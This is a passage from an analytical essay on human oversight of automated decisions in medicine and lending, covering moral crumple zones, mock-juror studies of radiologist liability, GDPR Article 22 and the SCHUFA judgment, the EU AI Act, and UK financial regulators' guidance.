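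Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She had no control over how the software classified Herzberg, but she bears some of the blame because she could have watched the road, which would probably have prevented the crash. Uber, however, was better placed to foresee the danger. The risk of complacency was well known, and with a fleet of test cars, Uber could expect some operator to stop watching, even if it couldn't know who or when. Vasquez's lawyer told the judge that a crash was inevitable with only one employee in the car.

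Only Vasquez received a criminal penalty, but Uber also faced consequences. It settled with the family and stopped testing in Arizona. Polk didn't explain why Uber wasn't charged, so outsiders can't tell whether the evidence against the company was weak or the law made a corporation hard to charge.

Doctors may fit the description better than Vasquez, since they may do everything properly and still take the blame. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to needless and harmful treatment, but a doctor who overrides it has to document the reasons and risks liability if the tool proves right. Toro-Tobon argues that putting a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. In *Clinicians in the Loop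 of Medical AI*, Price (2026) adds that research shows physicians are poorly prepared for this burden.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask what would give people enough control over a system to be responsible for what it does. They adapt Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control and propose two conditions:

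- *Tracking:* the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- *Tracing:* at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

Uber's car failed the tracking condition because it did not reliably respond to pedestrians outside crosswalks, although Uber wanted it to avoid them wherever they crossed.

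Suppose a bank's AI system refuses a loan to Rosa, a florist. The bank wants to lend to people who are likely to repay. Rosa's sales fall every summer and recover every autumn, but the system treats the summer figures as a sign that her business is failing. It would have refused her even if she had repaid ten earlier loans on time. The system fails the tracking condition because the bank's own reasons for lending support a different decision. The bank could discover this by changing one fact at a time in test applications. The result should change with the applicant's repayment record but not with facts the bank considers irrelevant, such as her first name.

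The tracing condition can fail even when several people are involved, because it requires one person who both knows the model's weaknesses and accepts responsibility for its effects. The loan officer who gives Rosa the news sees only the word "refuse". The data scientist who built the model knows that it handles seasonal businesses badly, but thinks its effects on applicants are the bank's concern. The head of lending accepts responsibility for every refusal but doesn't know the model's weaknesses.

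Asking the loan officer to approve each refusal would not help, because the officer would have no more information than before. But the bank could have meaningful control over refusals that nobody reviews individually, if the model's decisions depended on the right reasons and the head of lending understood the model. The law may still require a person to review those refusals.

The two conditions leave questions open. A model that refuses everyone in a poor district might serve the bank's interest in profit but violate its duty to be fair, so someone has to decide which reasons take priority before testing whether the model tracks them. A bank could also train a junior manager to understand the model and have them sign a statement accepting responsibility. If that manager had no power to change or stop the model, the bank would have met the tracing condition by creating a moral crumple zone.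 Sterz and colleagues' requirement that human overseers have causal power would rule this out.

### Ownership of treatment decisions

The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that clinicians must keep ownership of treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes (summarized in UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). AI may be able to identify a patient's illness, but choosing a treatment means deciding which risks this patient should accept, and that decision has no single correct answer. Many patients have several illnesses, or goals that differ from the outcomes measured in trials. Good care for them may depart from the technically correct answer, and someone has to be accountable when it does. Parsons and Rodman describe the clinician's lasting role as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty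 and answering for the decision that follows".

The American Medical Association (AMA) similarly holds that physicians remain responsible for balancing competing risks and for decisions that reflect each patient's circumstances and goals.

Parsons and Rodman also claim that a clinician who will have to answer for the result weighs options differently from a system that faces no consequences. That is plausible, but the difference may not always help the patient. A doctor may think harder about what a patient wants if they expect to meet again, but may also order unnecessary tests for fear of a lawsuit.

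Some treatments are also better than others even when no single one is correct. In the trial of GPT-4 on treatment decisions, for example, experts agreed on rules for scoring the answers. If an AI one day chose treatments that suited patients' goals better than doctors' choices did, Parsons and Rodman would have to show that a clinician's ownership of the decision justified somewhat worse results.

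Whether people must be able to judge a decision to be responsible for its outcome depends on the kind of responsibility. Liability does not require that ability, since a hospital can pay for an error that nobody there could have detected. Answerability may not require it either. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* considers whether people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply through a speech act, such as declaring that they do. A minister who resigns over a civil servant's mistake does something similar. But a declaration cannot make people blameworthy for an error they had no way to prevent, and it does not enable them to give the reasons that a patient may want to hear.

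Parsons and Rodman set a higher standard. According to UVA Research News, they think a clinician really owns a decision only if the clinician still reasons about it and has a stake in its outcome. The clinician must therefore have some ability to judge the decision. This is a difficulty for their view, because a treatment decision depends on a diagnosis that the clinician may be unable to check.

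Suppose an AI system puts the chance that a patient's lung nodule is cancer at 30%. If it is cancer, removing it would add four years to her life on average. The operation itself would cost her 0.4 years on average, whether or not the nodule is cancer, because some patients die in surgery. If *p* is the chance of cancer, the expected gain in years is

$$4p - 0.4$$

At 30%, surgery adds an average of 0.8 years of life. Below 10%, it does more harm than good. Dr Hale can discuss this trade-off with the patient, who may care more about the next six months than about living longer. They can reach a well-reasoned decision without knowing how the AI arrived at 30%.

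If they operate and the nodule is harmless, Dr Hale can explain why a 30% chance of cancer justified the risk. But suppose the system had used another patient's blood test, and the correct figure was 3%. Her reasoning about the trade-off was still sound, but she can't explain the wrong number, and she is to blame for it only if she should have noticed the mix-up. Whoever tested the system and managed its data has to answer for the error's part in the outcome.

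A doctor can therefore be responsible for the choice between risks without being able to judge every estimate behind it. Her share of the decision will shrink if AI also estimates how well each treatment would work and how the patient would feel about its side effects. She would then mostly be delegating. If the hospital held her responsible for the estimates without giving her evidence of their accuracy or the freedom to disregard them, she would be answering for an outcome she could not judge.

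## How jurors and the public blame doctors who use AI

If Dr Hale's patient sued her for malpractice, the patient would have to prove that Dr Hale owed a duty of care, that she breached it and that the breach caused the injury. Dr Hale would have breached her duty if she fell below the standard of care, the level of skill the law expects of a doctor. American courts traditionally based this standard on custom, meaning what other physicians normally do, though some now ask what a reasonable physician would have done (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*). A doctor can meet either standard and still be wrong. In the United States a lay jury usually decides the case after hearing expert witnesses from both sides. German courts rely more on independent, court-appointed experts (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical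 Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*).

Medical custom gives little guidance on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* observes that using medical AI is not yet customary and failing to use it is not yet negligent. A doctor might be liable for following wrong AI advice or, after rejecting correct advice, for disregarding available information. Courts have settled few of these questions, because most malpractice claims end in a private settlement and the rest take years. The same review cites a September 2026 article in which Sokol reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may be a factor. With few rulings to study, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented cases.

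### Missed findings that the AI had flagged

In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked American adults to judge a radiologist who was being sued by a patient or the patient's family over a missed abnormality. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 participants read about a brain bleed and 682 about a cancer. Each was asked only whether the radiologist had met their duty of care to the patient. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that a "no" counted as siding with the patient.

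The researchers randomly assigned each participant to read one of five versions. One version did not mention AI. In the other four, the AI had either flagged the abnormality or also missed it, and participants either learned the AI's error rate or did not. The table gives the brain bleed results reported in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026).

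| What jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, with its error rate | about 33% |
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

In the cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the tumour, again a higher share than when the AI had missed it too.

The AI's correct flag hurt the radiologist more than its agreement helped. If the five groups were of similar size, each had about 130 people. At that size, the 17-point rise from "no AI" to "AI flagged the bleed" is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 6-point fall when the AI agreed with the radiologist could easily be.

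Some of the extra blame may be reasonable. A radiologist who knows where to look has less excuse for missing a bleed than one who has to search the whole scan. But jurors know that the flag in their case was right, while the radiologist may have seen dozens that were wrong. In the screening example at the start, only 9 of 108 flags were right. Jurors need that kind of figure to judge whether dismissing a flag was careless, and they blamed the radiologist less often when they had the AI's error rate.

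Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think AI gets everything right, and feel more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes. That fits the cases where the AI flagged the abnormality, but not the drop from 50% to 33%, because there the radiologist had agreed with the AI. The error rate in that version was the false omission rate, the share of the AI's negative results that are wrong. A low rate could help the radiologist because, if a system that seldom misses a bleed missed this one, the bleed was probably hard to see.

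### Reading the scan before and after the AI's result

The same group then tested whether how the radiologist worked affects blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the study, which appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026. In the study's case, a patient arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke, and the treating physician wanted to give t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can make a brain bleed worse. The AI correctly flagged the CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

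The researchers randomly assigned 282 participants to one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist read it before and after seeing the AI's result and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient after a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after a double reading. These counts imply a true difference of about 11 to 33 percentage points. AJMC notes that the rate after a double reading was close to the rate in cases without AI, so the second reading seems to have removed most of the extra blame for disagreeing with the AI.

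The study did not investigate why. Double reading gave the radiologist an extra look at the scan and a first opinion that the AI could not have influenced, and either could have impressed the jurors. A version in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the flag would have separated these two effects. It is also unknown whether double reading protects a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

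Double reading may protect doctors without protecting patients. The veterinary radiologists who diagnosed first rarely revised their diagnosis, so if a hospital adopted double reading to reduce its legal risk, its radiologists might dismiss more correct flags. The second reading would also take up some of the time that AI is supposed to save.

### Accepting or rejecting treatment advice

Tobia and colleagues had already studied treatment decisions in March 2020. Their scenario came from an article by the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen, who thought that malpractice law favours standard care and would therefore discourage doctors from following unconventional AI advice. A physician consults the hospital's AI system about chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The system recommends either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The physician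 either accepts the advice or gives the other dose, and the patient is harmed in every version.

Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher score means less blame. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German physicians. The physicians stood in for the experts whom German courts appoint.

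| AI's advice and physician's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

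A physician who rejects the AI's advice to give the standard dose departs from both the AI and normal practice, and either could explain the low scores in the second row. Comparing physicians who gave the same dose isolates the effect of following the AI. In 2020, physicians who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had advised against it. For the nonstandard dose, the scores were 5.09 and 3.87, so following the AI raised the score by 1.22 for either dose. Physicians who gave the standard dose scored only 0.68 higher than those who gave the nonstandard one, when both followed the AI or both rejected its advice.

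American participants therefore cared about both whether the physician followed the AI and whether the physician gave the standard dose, but they cared more about the first. This contradicts the prediction of Price and colleagues, because a physician who rejected unconventional advice and gave the standard dose was no safer than one who accepted it. The same calculation for 2023 gives 0.42 for following the AI and 0.29 for the standard dose. Following the AI still had the larger effect, but both effects had shrunk by more than half. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasize that the result replicated, but the smaller effects matter more to a doctor who wants to know how much protection agreeing with the AI provides.

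German physicians were more lenient than either group of lay people. They gave about the same ratings to accepting standard advice as to accepting nonstandard advice, while German adults gave more weight to standard care.

Tobia and Bernstein both found that people blame doctors more for rejecting AI advice when the patient then comes to harm. When the AI was wrong, following it clearly raised doctors' ratings in Tobia's experiment, whereas the AI's agreement made little detectable difference to Bernstein's radiologists unless jurors knew its error rate. The results may differ because Bernstein's radiologists read scans while Tobia's doctors chose doses, or because Tobia's seven-point rating detected a small effect that Bernstein's yes-or-no verdict missed. Tobia and colleagues did not test a version without AI, so their experiment cannot show whether introducing AI makes a hospital's doctors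 more or less likely to lose a lawsuit.

### From mock jurors to verdicts

Participants in these experiments read a short description alone and answered online, whereas real jurors hear witnesses, see the scan and argue with one another. One expert might testify that most radiologists would have dismissed the flag, and another that no competent radiologist would have. Tobia and colleagues note that they could not test the effect of such testimony.

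These percentages also describe individuals, but juries decide as a group. Suppose 12 jurors are drawn at random from a population in which 75% of people would side with the patient. About 95% of such juries would start with a majority on the patient's side. If only 53% of people would side with the patient, about 47% of juries would start that way. A 22-point gap between individuals becomes a 48-point gap between juries before anyone has heard the evidence. Discussion could then widen or close the gap.

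The cases themselves cover very little of medicine: one missed bleed, one missed cancer and one dose of chemotherapy. Every story also ends in harm, because there would otherwise be no lawsuit. The experiments therefore measure how likely jurors are to blame a doctor once a patient has come to harm, and a doctor's risk depends on the chance of harm as well:

$$\text{risk of liability} = P(\text{harm}) \times P(\text{liable} \mid \text{harm})$$

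Suppose that when a patient is harmed, jurors would find against the doctor 50% of the time if she had followed the AI's advice and 75% of the time if she had rejected it. Rejecting the advice still lowers her risk of being found liable if it makes harm less than two-thirds as likely as following it would. In that case, a doctor with good reason to think the AI is wrong is safer overriding it, even if jurors dislike overrides.

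Hypothetical cases remain useful because most claims settle. A hospital's lawyers decide how much to offer by guessing what a jury would do, and they have few real verdicts to go on.

### The incentive to defer or to order more tests

Deferring to an AI's flag is especially attractive because it usually just means ordering another test. Suppose a radiologist sees no bleed in any of 100 flagged scans but thinks each has a 1% chance of a bleed she can't see. Follow-up scans for all 100 patients would catch one bleed on average and put 99 people through a needless scan, with little consequence for her. If she dismisses all the flags, she may be sued over the bleed she missed, and most mock jurors would side against her.

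Bernstein worries that this will lead to defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests to protect themselves, and his co-author Grayson Baird says that the risk of being blamed for disagreeing with AI pushes radiologists to go along with it. Both are inferring how doctors will behave from how jurors judged them, since none of the experiments tested how doctors decide whether to dismiss an AI flag.

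Some doctors appear to worry about being blamed whether they reject or follow AI advice. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, physicians were wary of the legal risk of departing from AI recommendations. One also expected that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died, the doctor would still be at fault.

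Evidence on how legal risk affects what doctors do with AI is less clear. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment gave AI predictions too little weight, but they could not be sued over those patients. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists who used AI raised almost the same number of false alarms as those who did not. This counts against the idea that AI always leads to many more defensive tests, though Swedish radiologists work under different law from American ones. A better test would compare how often doctors order follow-up scans for doubtful AI flags in places where their legal risk differs.

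### A liability shield for doctors

The American Medical Association wants legislators to change who pays. On 9 November 2026 its House of Delegates adopted a policy of seeking laws to protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or who decline its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, lists its other demands:

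- Physicians would not be liable when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended.
- Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors that require doctors to use a particular product would answer for harmful errors resulting from that requirement.
- AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

The AMA represents the people the shield would protect, and it had earlier called for limits on physicians' liability for using AI. But it has a good argument about control. An AI system might recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results, which the physician may have no way to check. Contracts can also leave doctors with the blame. In a wrongful-death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities, the developer escaped liability because its licence left final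 medical decisions to doctors. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that in October the AMA had published a framework that divides liability among physicians, developers and health systems, and that targets indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract agrees to cover the other's legal losses.

Public opinion gives doctors another reason to want protection. In a 2025 *JAMA Health Forum* article, Johns Hopkins researchers noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers argued that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people assume the operator controls the technology. This argument is close to Elish's account of the moral crumple zone.

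Shifting liability to developers works best when the product is at fault. In the cases with the highest rates of blame, the AI had correctly flagged the brain bleed and the radiologist had dismissed it, so a developer could fairly object to paying for the mistake. If the law also protected the radiologist for declining the AI's recommendation, the patient might have nobody to claim against. A narrower law could avoid this by providing that rejecting AI advice is not negligent in itself, while still allowing the patient to prove that the radiologist read the scan carelessly.

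A broad shield could also weaken a doctor's incentive to check the advice. Developers liable for missed diagnoses might lower the threshold for a flag, since a needless scan is less likely than a missed cancer to lead to a lawsuit. Doctors would then have more false alarms to dismiss or investigate. Higher insurance costs could keep some useful products off the market, especially those from small companies. Nobody has tested these predictions on a shield of this kind.

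Courts are increasingly finding AI companies responsible for what their systems do, Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim. But it can be difficult to hold a developer liable even when its product failed, because several companies may have built the system together, its workings may be too opaque to show who was at fault, and the harm may appear only after hospitals have begun using it. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how systems perform. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, is asking the US Food and Drug Administration to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. California's new laws make hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, responsible for AI in patient care, according to *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* (Pitts and Hennessy, 2026).

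The performance data the AMA demands could help doctors without shifting liability. A radiologist who dismissed a flag has a better defence if they can show a jury that the system often raises false alarms, but a patient's lawyer can use the same data against the radiologist if the system is rarely wrong.

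## Laws and supervisory rules that require a human in the decision

Malpractice law applies after a patient has been harmed, but other rules apply earlier and require a person to take part in a decision or supervise the system that makes it. Depending on the rule, a loan officer may need the authority to overturn a refusal, the training to recognize a bad one, or only the time to look at a case again if the applicant complains. One purpose of these rules is to have someone catch the system's errors, so it is fair to ask whether an institution that complies could show that its reviewers catch them.

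### When a credit score is itself a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that meet three conditions:

- There is a decision about a person.
- It rests solely on automated processing. This can include profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about someone, such as whether they will repay a loan.
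- It has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way, as when a website automatically refuses them credit.

A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

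Because the rule covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company might try to avoid it by having an employee click "approve". Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, such token involvement is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Dr Moss had both the authority and the competence, but he never opened the scan, so his approval would probably not count. Amsterdam's Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

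The Court of Justice of the EU went further in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to a German woman after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a large credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, withheld the weights as a trade secret, and argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

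If SCHUFA was right, Article 22 might have applied to nobody. The agency would have made no decision, and the lender's decision would not have been solely automated if an employee had taken part. The lender also couldn't have explained the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced it. The court avoided this gap by applying the three conditions to the score instead of the loan:

1. "Decision" has a broad meaning, which can include the result of calculating how likely someone is to pay.
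2. SCHUFA calculated that result automatically, by profiling.
3. The result significantly affected the woman because the lender drew strongly on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

Calculating the score was therefore itself an automated decision, no matter who signed the refusal, so SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions. The German court seriously doubted that the national credit-scoring law was compatible with EU law and could provide one. The Court of Justice left that question to the German court.

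The judgment leaves open how strongly a lender must draw on a score. Suppose loan officers refuse 97 of every 100 applicants who have a low score. They may be ignoring the files, or they may be reading every file and finding that the score is nearly always right. The rate of agreement is the same in both cases, as it was for the two doctors who each followed the AI in 20 of 25 disagreements. A lender could find out by giving its officers the same files with different scores. If their decisions change with the score and hardly ever with the contents of the file, the score determines the decision.

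Similar reasoning could apply to medicine. If a hospital almost always denied a treatment to patients with a low score, the company that calculated the score might be making automated decisions about them. Article 22 has stricter conditions for health data, so the company would find it harder to qualify for an exception. But the SCHUFA judgment concerned only credit agencies, and a doctor who examines the patient may rely on the score much less than a lender does.

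In a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessment had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be sufficient. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or data protection authority has to weigh that claim against her right to know.

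In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. The change would make automated lending easier to justify, but applicants would still have the right to human intervention afterwards.

### The British test of meaningful involvement

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from profiling. The Act doesn't define how much involvement is enough, but it allows ministers to specify cases that do or do not qualify. The SCHUFA judgment, which came after Brexit, does not bind UK courts, but the requirement to consider profiling may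 still lead them to look closely at a lender that nearly always follows a score.

In a larger change, UK law now generally permits significant automated decisions, provided that the organization tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British bank could therefore reject an application from Rosa, the florist with seasonal sales, without anyone looking at it, as long as a person would consider it if she objected. A hospital would have much less freedom to automate a decision about a patient.

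Under both laws, people lose the special right to contest a decision once a human is meaningfully involved, because the decision is no longer solely automated. Suppose a loan officer reads Rosa's file conscientiously but always misunderstands seasonal businesses. The officer's involvement may well count as meaningful, since neither law's definition requires success at catching errors. Rosa could then be worse off than if a computer had refused her and she had been able to demand a review.

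### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate duties for the provider, who develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, the institution that uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is behaving abnormally;
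- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

This comes closer than the GDPR to the conditions for agency, because it covers knowledge as well as the power to intervene. But awareness of automation bias may do little to prevent it. Skitka's training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. It is also unclear how a developer could design a system that makes a radiologist "remain aware" of the bias. One possibility is to show accuracy ratings beside each recommendation, as the follow-up to the planted-error experiment did for physicians.

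Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals and banks, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they use a high-risk system to help make decisions about people, such as lending decisions, they must tell those people. Banks can satisfy the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that already apply to them.

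The logs could be valuable evidence if they record how often staff overrode the system. But the institution can tell which overrides were right only if it also finds out what happened to the patients and borrowers.

None of these duties applies yet to the systems in question. They were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

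| Use of AI | Why it is high-risk | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Judging individuals' creditworthiness or giving them a credit score | The Act lists this use, with an exception for detecting fraud | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices | The AI is a device or a safety part of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it | 2 August 2028 |

Until then, existing medical device and data protection law governs a European radiologist's use of AI, and a European lender still has to comply with the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment.

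### Personal duties of senior managers

UK financial regulation assigns responsibility to named people who usually do not make the individual decision. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager of a bank or insurer has a written statement of their responsibilities. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 allows the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to penalize a manager personally if the firm broke a rule, the breach occurred in the manager's area, and the manager did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it. The FCA has to prove all three. Its conduct rules also require senior managers who delegate a task to choose an appropriate person and supervise them effectively.

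At Rosa's bank, the head of lending did not know that the model handled seasonal businesses badly. Under this regime, this ignorance would be no defence if reasonable steps, such as asking the data scientist about the model's weaknesses, would have revealed the problem. The loan officer who only passed on the word "refuse" would be a less likely target. The regime offers some protection against moral crumple zones because it focuses on whoever had the power to change how the bank made decisions.

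What counts as reasonable steps with AI is less settled. Firms that responded to a consultation told the regulators that existing governance and the senior managers' regime were sufficient, according to the Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023). But in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticized the regulators' "wait-and-see" approach, the law firm Ropes & Gray reports. The committee wanted practical guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers need about AI that could cause harm, according to another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard. The FCA has also consulted on whether one senior manager should have specific responsibility for AI, according to Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*.

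### The FCA on false comfort

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and from tests with firms. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the publication has 20 short case studies and covers tools that staff use to support their decisions, including those from outside suppliers. The examples create no new requirements, and firms must decide for themselves what is proportionate.

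Regulators often recommend human review, but the FCA has warned that adding a reviewer does not automatically reduce risk, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). Firms can come to depend on manual checks that give them false comfort while faults in the model or its governance remain. The FCA also cautioned against letting oversight become a box-ticking exercise. If people keep having to step in, the firm should consider changing the model or its use, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026).

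According to Mondaq, the FCA does not expect senior managers to be technical experts, but they must understand a system well enough to challenge its use. The FCA also found firms that had introduced AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that staff at these firms had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge a decision. An employee there might spot an error but lack the causal power to act on it.

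The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that firms' incident reporting must extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. If firms reported both consistently, the FCA could begin to estimate how often human review works, because a near-miss may be an error that a reviewer caught and a failure may be one that a reviewer missed. A high count of near-misses could be a sign of good oversight, though, since firms that look harder will find more of them.

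### How financial firms oversee AI

The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth industry survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 respondents used AI. The figure was 75% in 2024, but the mix of firms and the scope of the questions have changed since then, so part of the increase may not be real. Most of the detailed results come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey, and they describe those firms rather than the whole industry.

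Of these 105 firms, 80% had deployed AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves. Most agents supported decisions that people made and carried out. Only about two firms (2%) reported agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned uses, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

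A person therefore still has the last word on most of these decisions, at least formally, but firms may not know how well that arrangement works. In the survey, human approval and reviews before deployment were common, while continued monitoring and periodic reviews were much less so. This is a problem because complacency tends to set in after a system has worked well for a while, and a review before deployment cannot detect it.

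Reviewers may also know little about the systems that matter most. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered highly material. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding of systems they had built themselves, compared with 24% for systems from suppliers. For highly material systems from suppliers, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts. Even if a contract pays for the damage when a model fails, it doesn't help a loan officer recognize the failure.

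Some firms would prefer rules that focus less on human review of individual decisions. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants at its meetings in late 2025 said AI agents cast doubt on the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring the outcomes of whole systems. Firms have an interest in cheaper oversight, but testing outcomes would also show whether their reviewers improve decisions.

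The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has set out 12 non-binding practices for the industry. Like the FCA's examples, they can influence what supervisors ask for but do not themselves require a bank to produce evidence.

All these rules apply to firms, but many people now get financial advice without going through one. According to The Legal 500, chatbots that give general information rather than a personal recommendation are outside UK financial regulation. A saver who relies on such a chatbot is the only person reviewing its advice, and has no training to do so. The Paypers reports that only 40% of consumers realize they have no recourse after acting on a chatbot's advice.

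### Green's case against oversight rules

Laws that require human oversight assume that people can provide it. Ben Green disputed this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies. Some prohibited or restricted decisions made without a person, some emphasized that staff could override the algorithm, and some required human involvement to be meaningful.

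The first is that people are generally unable to do what the policies require. They defer to wrong advice, override good advice and often cannot tell the two apart. Explanations and warnings have not reliably solved the problem. Much of the evidence from medicine and aviation is consistent with this.

Green's second objection is that oversight rules legitimize flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of an inaccurate or unjust algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. If the official misses an error, the agency and the developer can blame the official. The rule, which was supposed to protect the public, then protects the institution by creating a moral crumple zone.

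Green proposes instead to move the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification through a democratic process. An agency that could not show its officials catch errors would have to find a better arrangement or do without the algorithm.

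People can oversee algorithms in some cases, so a claim that they never can is too broad. Endoscopists were usually right when they overrode an AI about colorectal lesions, and the Swedish screening trial succeeded with a radiologist in every decision. These exceptions still support Green's remedy, because nobody could have known which arrangements would work without testing them.

Staff who know they are in a trial before the system is adopted may be unusually careful, and they may stop checking after a year in which the system is nearly always right. An institution would therefore have to repeat the test. Democratic approval suits a welfare office better than a private bank, where a regulator would have to take the public's place. Small lenders might find the evidence too expensive to collect, although several lenders that use the same system could share the cost.

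### What a named person is for

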